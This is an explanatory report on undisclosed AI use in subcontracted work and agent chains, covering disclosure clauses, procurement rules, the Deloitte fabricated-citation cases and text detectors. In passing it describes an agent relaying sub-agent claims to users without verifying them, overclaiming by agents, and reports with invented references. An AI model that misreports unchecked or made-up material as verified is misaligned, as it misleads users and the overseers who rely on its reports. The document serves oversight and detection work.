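# Detecting undisclosed AI in subcontracted work and in chains of AI agents

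## What invisible delegation is and why it weakens oversight

Invisible delegation means giving all or part of a task to an AI system without the knowledge of whoever assigned the task. Suppose a city hires a consulting firm to review the safety plan for a new tram line, and the firm hires a freelance engineer to write the chapter on braking. The engineer gives the chapter to an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to work on a task over several steps), which sends part of the work to a second AI model run by another company. The city receives a report under the firm's name and doesn't know that the engineer, the agent, and the second model worked on it.

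The city is the principal, the person or body that assigns a task and answers for the result. A delegate is any person, firm or AI system that accepts the task, so the firm is the city's delegate and the engineer is the firm's. The sequence from the city to the second model is the delegation chain. Invisible delegation starts when the engineer hands the chapter to the agent. The firm may have broken its contract earlier by hiring the engineer without disclosing it, but that is ordinary undisclosed subcontracting.

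Delegation is invisible when the principal does not know about it, whether or not the principal allows it. A city's contract may permit AI drafting, for example, yet the city may not know that any took place. Some uses of software are too minor to count as delegation. Few people would say that an engineer who runs a spelling checker on a chapter has delegated the chapter.

### Four forms

The simplest case is a worker who uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can write, answer questions and direct other software. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with 24,661 submitted papers and 17,886 reviewers. The organisers banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others to use them for limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards with 1,486 respondents, 22.5%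 of the reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted at least one use that the rules expressly excluded. Both figures are self-reported by people who chose to answer, so the true shares could be higher or lower. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks that an online platform gives to many people, may also be tempted to use LLMs without saying so.

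A supplier or its subcontractor can also bring in the AI, and the principal may never have dealt with the person who used it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described such a chain. OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and some of them work through Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit LLMs and that it removes anyone it catches using them. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Cox's internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors are good evidence that contractors do this and lose their jobs for it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

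In the third form, an agent passes work to other software. It may start a sub-agent, which is another agent that does part of the task, or make a tool call, which is a request to a program that may itself be an AI model. This can happen without anyone intending to hide it. The user knows that an agent is at work but sees a single answer, with no sign of which parts came from elsewhere or whether anything checked them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic admitting that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

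Model substitution means answering a customer's request with a different model from the one advertised. A provider might sell access to an expensive model but send some requests to a cheaper one. The customer already knows that an AI does the work, so a test for machine-written text would not reveal the substitution.

### Delegation as a transfer of authority and accountability

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind give a reason for the principal to care who did the work, even if the work arrives. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), they argue that delegation is more than dividing a task into pieces. They define it as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, and establishes trust between the parties. In the tram case, authority would include the right to open the city's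 engineering drawings. Responsibility is the duty to get the braking chapter right, and accountability means having to answer for it if the chapter is wrong.

In their account of a chain with three parties, A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C. A has no contract with C, so A cannot directly check C's work or hold C liable. B must do the checking. B delivers its own work with an attestation, a signed statement about who did the work and how it went. A then checks the part B did and whether B properly checked C. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B, which cannot avoid liability by blaming C but can seek recourse from C.

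The same reasoning applies to monitoring during the work. A may be unable to watch C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that A monitor B's ability to monitor C, with a trusted third party certifying B's procedures.

This arrangement works less well in longer chains. They write that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a human user to audit a sub-delegate many agents away. The danger is an "accountability vacuum", in which the final act is so far removed from the original intention that nobody is clearly answerable for it. They propose "liability firebreaks", which are set points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would support this.

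This design is a proposed framework, presented without an experiment to show that it works. It also assumes that B admits C exists, since B cannot otherwise pass on a signed report about C. Invisible delegation breaks that assumption. The city in the example could still sue the firm over a bad braking chapter, because its contract with the firm survives. But it could not ask beforehand how the engineer had checked the agent's output, because it did not know there was an engineer or an agent.

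### What the overseer loses

Often the principal wants a person's judgement, and the document is only evidence that someone exercised it. Under ICML's more permissive policy, for example, reviewers could use an LLM to understand a paper or polish their own prose, but not to assess the paper's quality, find its weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. A review is supposed to show that a qualified person read the paper and formed a view, and it can't show that if a model formed the view, even if the view is correct.

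The ICML organisers randomly assigned part of the pool to the two policies, and Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on outcomes, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5% and average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. This does not establish that the loss is small, because both policies prohibited delegating judgement. Some reviewers broke each policy, but the experiment compared the two rules and did not test what happens when a model does the whole review. In the survey, reported LLM use was 22.5% under one policy and 91.5% under the other. Since such a large difference in how people worked barely changed the average scores, a principal who watches only the scores should not expect to notice it.

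Independence between reviewers is a further casualty. A principal who asks several people for an opinion hopes that their mistakes will differ, so that agreement means something. If they all quietly consult LLMs, the mistakes may coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine LLMs from seven model families. They answered short reasoning questions about sentences, and Kohli counted an answer as an error when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The measure is the effective number of votes:

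effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine votes if their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and one vote if they all err on the same questions (r = 1). On the main set of 1,000 questions, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so human errors are not fully independent either.

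With the same formula and the same correlation, three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. This figure is only illustrative, because Kohli tested models answering alone, and a person who reads the material and then consults an LLM will presumably keep some independence. The correlation could also be higher, since secret users may well favour the same popular product, while Kohli's panel mostly mixed developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among models from the same developer. It reports the same for more accurate models, so better models would not solve the problem.

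The principal also loses control over where its data goes. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that some of the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers read real users' conversations, which can include sensitive personal information. A contractor who pasted such a conversation into an outside chatbot would be sending it to a company that neither the user nor OpenAI had chosen. Checking the quality of the ratings later could not undo the disclosure. ICML's permissive policy dealt with this risk separately from the question of judgement. It allowed reviewers to give a submission only to LLM tools that do not train on logged data and that limit how long they keep it.

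Invisible delegation also makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Agent A passes a task to Agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the add-on was picked during the run. An investigator can see the last link and would naturally blame it. Proof of authority has the same weakness. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no protocol can establish which human authorised an action three or four steps down the chain.

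Responsibility can also fall on someone who had no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", where a human expert sits in the chain mainly to absorb liability. The freelance engineer who signs a chapter without working through it is in a similar position, though by choice.

### When hidden AI use does little harm

Hidden delegation weakens oversight very little for some tasks. Tomašev and colleagues rank tasks by verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to confirm that the result is right. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is at the easy end, and the principal need not trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research is at the hard end and requires either a trusted delegate or expensive human oversight. In the tram report, another engineer can recompute a stopping distance in minutes, so it hardly matters what produced the figure. But it matters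 a good deal who or what decided that the safety margin is large enough for a street full of schoolchildren, because that is a judgement.

However, the check has to cover everything the principal cares about. A program may pass all its tests and still contain a concealed backdoor, one of the threats the DeepMind researchers list. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the delegate leaked confidential material while producing it. Hidden AI use is close to harmless when the check is thorough, the data is not sensitive and the principal wanted only the result. The principal may still object to paying an expert's rate for AI work, but that is a dispute about price.

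### What a check can get wrong, and which question it answers

A check's false-positive rate is the share of honest work it wrongly flags. Its sensitivity, usually called power when a statistical test covers a whole service, is the share of delegated work it flags. People often confuse these numbers with the chance that a flagged piece of work was delegated, which also depends on how common delegation is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports involve hidden delegation, and a check has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 18 of the 20 delegated reports and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so most of the flagged reports are honest. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) makes the same point about academic publishing, where violations are rare and submissions are many.

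Whether a delegate used AI, which AI it used, and whether the principal had authorised the use are separate questions, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for another. Model substitution concerns only which AI was used. In the contractor's case at OpenAI, the only question was whether any AI was used, because the contract prohibited all of it.

Authorisation is the hardest of the three to judge from the finished work. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other writes every word but pastes the confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which breaks the rules. A detector of machine-written text would be more likely to flag the first reviewer. At ICML, asking an LLM to explain a difficult paper was acceptable under one policy and a violation under the other, though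 the resulting reviews could be identical. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore want any check to consider which rule applied, along with evidence of how the person worked, such as notes, edit histories and tool logs.

This also changes the error rates. Flagging the reviewer who used AI to correct their English is a success if the overseer wants to know whether AI touched the text, but a false positive if the overseer wants to know whether the reviewer broke a rule. If a vendor quotes a false-positive rate for the easier question of whether AI was used, the overseer learns little about how often the detector will flag reviewers who broke no rule.

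Records of permission have the opposite gap. A delegation credential, a signed record that one party has given another limited authority to act, can help show that an agent was entitled to do something. Nian and colleagues treat who caused an outcome as a separate question, which remains largely open when several agents are involved. The firm in the tram example could hold a valid authorisation from the city and still not know which model wrote the chapter on braking.

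## Setting disclosure duties that reach every subcontractor

In the tram example, the city will learn what wrote the braking chapter only if someone in the chain has a duty to tell it. That duty usually has to come from a contract, and the city's only contract is with the consulting firm. That contract therefore needs a rule about the firm's own use of AI and a flow-down clause, a term that a supplier must also impose on its subcontractors.

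### Which uses to restrict, and what counts as AI

The first step is to sort the uses of AI. Access * Ability's *Restricting Vendor Use of AI in Client Engagements* (2026), a newsletter article with sample contract wording, prohibits some uses (such as drafting, coding or analysis that ends up in the finished work), permits others (spelling checkers, calculators, basic search), and requires the client's written approval for everything in between. For the tram report, the city might allow spelling checkers, ban the use of AI to decide whether a safety margin is adequate, and allow AI drafting from the engineer's own notes if the firm discloses it.

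Requiring approval gives the city more control than requiring disclosure, but city staff have to answer every request, and a supplier who expects to wait a week has a reason not to ask. Disclosure is enough where the city would nearly always approve.

The ICML reviewers' survey answers showed that a total ban is hard to hold people to. According to the newsletter, a ban also raises costs because work done only by humans is more expensive, and clients who pretend otherwise pressure the vendor to cheat.

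The definition of AI should describe what the software does, because a list of products goes out of date and people may not think of a familiar program as AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis said in *Cracking AI and Outsourcing Conundrums (Part 3)* that service providers may overlook generative features in word processors and help-desk systems. A workable definition covers any feature that generates or rewrites text, code, images or analysis, or that recommends a decision. It should apply whether the feature is built in, reached over the internet or run on the supplier's own computer.

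### What to report, and when

A bare statement that "AI tools may have assisted" gives the city nothing to act on. Six items are enough for most work, and the engineer could fill them in for the braking chapter in a few minutes:

| Item | Example entry | Use to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Writing agent, on the engineer's own subscription | Tells it which settings and logs to ask for |
| Model | Name and version, or "chosen automatically" | Reveals whether several experts relied on the same model |
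| Provider | The company running the model, if different from the tool's seller | Identifies who received the data |
| Task | First draft from the engineer's notes; no part in setting the safety margin | Separates drafting from judgement |
| Data | Notes and brake test results; no city drawings | Shows whether confidential material left the chain |
| Human review | Engineer recomputed every stopping distance and opened every cited standard | Gives the city something to spot-check |

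The last item should describe how the output was checked, because a box confirming that someone verified it is much easier to tick without checking anything.

These entries go out of date when suppliers change tools or AI companies change the model under the same product name. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a March 2026 draft from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, would have addressed this by requiring contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI provider. They would also have had to report, within seven days of noticing it, any change that made outputs materially less truthful or weakened safeguards. Advance notice cannot work for a product that picks a model for each request. For such systems, the draft required a record of "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", so that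 the customer could see afterwards which model handled each request.

### Flow-down, audit and remedy

The flow-down clause has to cover freelancers as well as firms, and it has to require each party to pass the same clause on to its own subcontractors. Otherwise it binds only the first subcontractor. Access * Ability would also let the client demand copies of the relevant subcontract terms. Sample wording in *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, bars subcontractors from using AI to process customer data or to generate outputs without the customer's express approval. The restriction on generating outputs matters because a subcontractor can have a model write a whole chapter without sending it any customer data.

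Auditors need records to inspect. The newsletter's list includes prompts, outputs, software licences and browser history, kept until the deadline for bringing a lawsuit has passed, though it concedes that most commercial AI tools do not produce reliable logs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the US government, opposed a logging requirement in a later GSA draft. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that making every employee log every use would be unworkable, and that naming the LLM used on the contract was sufficient. Contractors have an interest in lighter duties, but the objection to logging routine use is fair. A principal could ask for full prompt histories only where the work involves judgement or confidential material.

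As remedies, the newsletter proposes termination without a chance to fix the breach, fixed damages for each incident, and having humans redo the work at the vendor's expense. It also calls for vendors to report accidental AI use promptly. These proposals conflict because a firm that finds an employee has used a banned feature by mistake will hesitate to report it if the report ends the contract. A better rule would set a lighter consequence for prompt, voluntary reports, such as redoing the affected pages, and keep termination for concealment.

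### How this differs from data protection law

European law already has a rule with most of these parts. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a "processor", a company that handles personal data on behalf of another, the "controller". A processor needs the controller's prior written authorisation to engage another processor. If that authorisation is general rather than specific to one company, the processor must tell the controller about every addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The processor must also bind the new company to the same data protection obligations, and it remains fully liable to the controller if that company fails to meet them. Article 28 also provides for audit rights.

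Drafters can reuse this system, for which many suppliers already keep a list of their sub-processors. But the list records where personal data goes, not who did the work. A chapter on tram brakes may contain no personal data, so the engineer and the AI company would not appear on any list. An engineer who runs a model on a laptop engages no other company, so the list would not show the model's use even if it wrote every word. A cloud company may be listed because it stores files, and its entry could stay the same after the supplier starts using that company's language model to write reports.

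### What governments require

US federal policy moved away from covering hidden AI use during 2026. GSA intended its March draft for contracts for AI capabilities, and contractors would have had to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system used in the work. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the June draft instead applied wherever an LLM would process government data, unless the LLM was part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase. The Coalition feared that contracting officers would read these exceptions narrowly and apply the draft to employees' use of AI for drafting, summarising and research.

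GSA conceded this point in its final clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a policy that departs from its standing regulations and needs no formal rulemaking, though a formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026) reports in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies only when the government is buying AI. Contractors' internal use is exempt as long as the government neither receives nor accesses the tools, unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the flow-down reaches subcontractors who design, develop, deploy or operate an LLM that processes government data for the product or service being bought.

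A federal agency that orders a safety report is buying a report, so this clause would normally not require the contractor to disclose anything about the model that wrote a chapter. An agency that wants to know must have its contracting officer bring internal use into scope, or write its own term. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose comment on the June draft Will quotes, argued for the narrower flow-down: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That principle is reasonable for protecting data, but like Article 28, it does not ensure that a principal can find out whose judgement it paid for.

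The UK approach is wider but weaker. *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* (2025), a policy note for central government bodies, recognises that AI is increasingly used to deliver "non-AI" services and suggests that buyers may wish to make suppliers declare it. It supplies three model questions, two on whether the bidder used AI to write the bid and one on whether the products or services on offer include AI. Buyers can leave these questions out and should not score the answers. None of the questions mentions subcontractors, and bidders answer them before the work starts, so the answers don't cover a freelancer who joins six months later.

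Australia comes closest to the duty that the tram example needs. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) describes model clauses that the government published in March 2025 for services in which the seller may use AI and for made-to-order AI systems. The law firm Mallesons notes that the clauses are optional and advises agencies to include at least the notification terms in all contracts for goods and services. Sellers must also monitor their own supply chains, but Mallesons suspects that many do not yet do so in a way that an auditor could check. The government has since gone further, with a plan to require all suppliers under whole-of-government arrangements to disclose any intended use of AI, according to the newspaper Oberon Review.

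### The evaluators' own use

Bidders complain that they have to disclose their use of AI to agencies, but agencies don't have to disclose theirs to bidders. Timm, a lawyer who represents US contractors, makes this case in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*. Two 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office require civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and to take precautions with "high-impact" ones, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Timm considers bid evaluation a high-impact use. Timm found more than 50 generative or similar AI uses connected with procurement or administration in the 2026 inventories, only one of which an agency had labelled high-impact. The few solicitations that warned bidders about AI evaluation all came from the Defense Department, which the memoranda exempt.

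Some of this depends on Timm's reading of "high-impact", and a tool that helps draft a solicitation is very different from one that ranks bids. The argument is stronger for evaluators who use unapproved chatbots and leave no record. Federal rules require independent, documented judgement from human evaluators, but a losing bidder who suspects a model scored the bids has almost no way to show it. One company made that allegation in a protest decided in January 2026 and dropped it for lack of evidence. An agency could avoid the problem by having its evaluators fill in the same six items as its suppliers.

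### Where the clauses lose their hold

A flow-down clause works only if the next party will sign it. Large AI companies sell on standard terms, and a consulting firm with a few hundred subscriptions has little power to change them. The Coalition told GSA that its members often cannot compel an LLM provider to cooperate or to reveal how a model works. *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions*, written for customers by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, advises them to expect that audit rights will often not reach the companies behind foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The fallback is a promise from the main contractor to make good-faith efforts to enforce whatever audit rights it has, or to pass on the reports and attestations that the model provider makes available.

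Those documents are worth having, but they describe the provider's general practice. A security report will not show that an engineer used the service for a braking chapter. Open-weight models add another difficulty because anyone can download and run them, so the developer may never have dealt with the contractor. The trade association PSC (2026) called the flow-down obligations for developers of these models unworkable.

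Default software settings can put a supplier in breach without any decision on its part. If a software company's update adds a summarising or drafting feature and turns it on for everyone, a supplier who truthfully declared "no AI" in January could be in breach by March. The sample terms from Access * Ability provide that a client has not approved a feature just because it is on by default. This settles who is at fault, but it doesn't help the supplier notice the feature. Requiring suppliers to review the AI settings of listed software every quarter, and before each delivery, would make them more likely to notice it.

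### Why people stay silent

Even a well-drafted duty depends on someone choosing to report, and experiments suggest that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. The research comprised 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The researchers traced the effect to legitimacy, meaning that participants saw using AI as a less proper way to do the job. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

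Exposure by somebody else costs even more trust, according to the University of Arizona article on the findings. That ought to favour disclosure, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure costs a supplier *d* in lost goodwill, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence is then the cheaper choice whenever

p × e < d

If a contractor loses 10 units by disclosing AI use and 20 by being exposed, silence has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from silence is only 2 units. A contractual penalty would have to add 80 units to the loss from exposure to make the two choices equal, since 0.1 × (20 + 80) = 10. The numbers are invented, and the experiments measured trust rather than how often contractors hide AI use, but the example shows why a small penalty without checks will change little.

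A principal can also make disclosure less harmful to suppliers. The UK tries to do this with unscored questions, although evaluators cannot forget an answer they have read, and the finding on mandatory disclosure suggests that some loss of trust will remain. Disclosure can even help a supplier when the buyer wants AI. Timm describes a US weather and ocean agency that paid a 15% premium to a contractor who promised to keep documents up to date with Google's Gemini. Suppliers have the most to lose from disclosure when the client is paying for a named expert's own judgement, which is also when the client most needs to know about AI use.

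### One clause through three tiers

The city could put the following term, an illustration rather than tested legal wording, into its contract with the consulting firm:

> The Supplier may use AI only for the tasks listed in Schedule A, and must report the tool, model, provider, task, data and human review before each new use. The Supplier must report any change to these details within five working days of learning of it. The Supplier must include this whole clause, including this requirement, in every subcontract, and send the City a copy before the subcontractor starts. The Supplier must keep prompts, outputs and dated drafts for six years and show them to the City on request. If an AI provider refuses any of these terms, the Supplier must report the refused terms before using the service, and remains liable for the result. The Supplier must redo work affected by an unreported use at its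 own cost, and the City may terminate the contract for deliberate concealment.

The firm is the first tier. It reports a meeting-summary feature in its office software, then hires the freelance engineer and sends the city the signed subcontract. Because of paragraph 3, the city now knows that the engineer exists.

At the second tier, the engineer is the "Supplier" and the firm takes the city's role, so she reports to the firm, which must pass her reports to the city under its own contract. She wants an agent to draft the chapter from her notes. Schedule A allows drafting but reserves the safety margin for a person, and she reports the six items on that basis.

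The company that sells the agent is the third tier, and it offers only its standard terms. Under paragraph 5, the engineer reports that the company accepts no audits and will not say which outside models the agent may call. This report lets the city decide how to limit the agent's use. It might accept the agent for drafting but withhold the engineering drawings from it, and pay a second engineer to recompute the stopping distances. If the agent then sends part of the chapter to another company's model, perhaps no one in the chain will be able to name that model. The engineer still answers to the firm for the chapter, and the firm answers to the city, so she is in effect the "liability firebreak" that the DeepMind researchers proposed.

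The clause is weakest if the engineer uses AI and doesn't report it. The firm would be in breach without knowing it, and the city would have a good claim but no evidence. If the city exercised its audit right and received an empty prompt log, it couldn't tell whether the engineer had used no AI or had deleted her chat history. The dated drafts in paragraph 4 are more useful, because a chapter that took three weeks to write should have left earlier versions and calculations behind, and these take some effort to invent afterwards.

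## Checking commissioned reports and expert reviews

If the engineer in the tram example uses AI and doesn't disclose it, the city has to look for evidence in the chapter itself. Three reports that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for governments show the kind of evidence that tends to turn up. In each case, someone outside the government noticed it first, after the report was public.

### Three Deloitte reports

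In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. The 237-page report cost about A$440,000 and appeared in July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found over a dozen fabricated items in the report attributed to his colleagues and alerted the media.

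A journalist then sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors, which the department later released with its letters to Deloitte. The report attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article under Carolyn Adams's name that appeared not to exist. Terry Carney had written an article for the journal issue that Deloitte cited, but it had a different title and was about conditions on welfare. Deloitte had used it to support a point about modular software design. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reported.

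The client already knew about some of the AI use, as Deloitte explained in a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Department of Finance released. The employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department the cause of the errors. The department replied that no one had told it that generative AI was the cause, and that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI.

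The department demanded the last instalment back, A$97,587.11 or roughly 22% of the price. Deloitte agreed to repay it, according to a department statement in BABL AI's *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract After AI Errors*. Deloitte stood by its findings and issued a corrected version in September. The covering letter for that version lists only one addition about AI, a methodology note on the code-analysis tool that the client had approved. The note does not mention the AI use that had caused the errors. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

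The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte just under C$1.6 million for a 526-page report on its health workforce. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the Independent, a local news outlet, found in November 2025 that the report drew on made-up papers for cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with papers they never wrote. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, had worked with only three of the six other people named beside her on one of these papers. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said that AI had not written the report but "was selectively used to support a small number of research citations". Paoli mentions no earlier disclosure, and nobody had announced a refund at that point. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported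 in August 2026 that a watchdog considered itself unable to investigate. Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped to write the government's response to the Independent.

Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth, and Deloitte disclosed in the report that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that critics began to point out made-up references in October 2026, starting with a post on Reddit. Guardian Australia then checked the sums in an appendix. One gave a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported that other critics attacked the assumptions and the "nice round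 numbers".

Deloitte called the reference errors minor. The state first told the firm to correct and reissue the report and later pressed for a fast refund, though it said it had been told the findings were unaffected. Cedar News' one-sentence item *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reports that the state has since suspended Deloitte from government work. Officials knew from the disclosure that a model had helped find the research, so they had good reason to check the references before publishing the report.

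### Why the known cases are a poor sample

These cases came to light because the reports were public, some readers knew the field well enough to doubt a reference, and anybody could look up the errors. A confidential report to a city's transport office has far fewer readers. If the Deloitte teams had checked every citation against its source, Rudge and the Independent would have found nothing, even if a model had written whole chapters.

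Checking references and sums therefore catches only careless AI use. The number of known cases depends on how often an attentive reader checks careless work, so it cannot show how common undisclosed AI use is. The run of Deloitte cases also doesn't show that the firm is worse than its competitors. Journalists had reason to look at its other reports after the first case, and Stanciuc notes that KPMG and PwC have had similar trouble.

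The evidence may also get scarcer. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are old models in late 2026. An agent that opens each source before citing it should invent fewer sources.

An error does not prove AI use either. People mistype titles and add columns wrongly, and nobody has shown that a model produced the A$399 million total. A citation of a book that its supposed author has never heard of is much stronger evidence, because people rarely invent a publisher and page numbers by accident.

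### A procedure for checking a report

The city should check the tram report before it makes the final payment, while it can still withhold money.

1. **Sample the citations.** Pick references at random, then add every reference that supports a main conclusion. For the braking chapter, these would include the source of any friction value or safety margin.
2. **Open each source.** Confirm that it exists, that the author and title match, and that it supports the sentence that cites it. Correcting the title of Carney's article would not have been enough, because the article was about conditions on welfare and not software design. Compare quotations with the original word for word, and write to the supposed author if a work cannot be found.
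3. **Recompute the figures.** Add up every total from its parts and trace a few of the inputs back to where they came from. Adding two numbers was enough to find the A$260 million gap in the Perth report.
4. **Ask for working papers and drafts.** Useful items are the source list, spreadsheets with their formulas intact, notes and dated drafts. In the federal case, Deloitte's team had given the AI tool a complete source list and draft citations. Comparing these with the published footnotes would have shown what changed during formatting.

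The size of the sample determines what it can find. If a share *q* of the references is fabricated, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of a report's references are fabricated, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 79% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. A sample of 30 with no fabricated references doesn't rule out even a 10% fabrication rate, because that result would still occur about 4% of the time.

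AI has also made working papers easier to fake. An appeals board found that a US government contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). A spreadsheet with formulas linking the raw measurements to the final figure is more convincing than a folder of PDFs, because the city can change an input and see whether the final figure changes accordingly.

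### AI-written peer reviews

This procedure is of little use for a peer review, which may contain no references or calculations. The conference asked for the review because it wanted a particular expert's judgement.

Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an LLM had written reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but he couldn't prove it. The reviews were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and asked for analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally request, as *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reported. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews, and Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, took up the offer. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more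 than half.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the 21% figure is not the share of reviewers who broke the rules. A review might also count as "fully AI-generated" even if a person supplied all the judgement.

### How text detectors work, and how accurate they are

Most modern detectors are classifiers, models trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. They detect habits of vocabulary, phrasing and rhythm. Pangram's classifier divides a document into stretches of text called windows and labels each one. The document's score is the percentage of windows labeled AI-generated. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, warns that a score of 100% means there was substantive AI use in many parts of the text, not that AI wrote every word.

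The best evidence of a low false-positive rate comes from text written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram ran its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022 and reported no confusion between fully human and fully AI-generated reviews. The NeurIPS organisers cite internal and external audits that put the false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag at most about 76 of the 75,800 ICLR reviews. Even at ten times that rate, most of the 15,899 flags would be correct.

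The organisers were nevertheless surprised when 273 of the 969 papers submitted to their 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, scored 100%. The same detector had classified only 1% of ICLR's accepted papers as AI-generated. At the audited false-positive rate, about one of the 273 would be a false positive. That rate may not hold for position papers, however, and an audit of other kinds of writing cannot show whether it does.

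These figures also apply to the easy comparison, between entirely human and entirely AI text. Short text is harder to classify because it contains fewer of the patterns a classifier relies on. Editing removes some of these patterns, and when a person and a model write a text together, a single window may contain sentences from both. Such a passage often has no correct label, for instance when the person supplied the argument and the model wrote the sentences.

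### Watermarks in a model's output

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company adds as its model writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured group and compare that with the number expected by chance.

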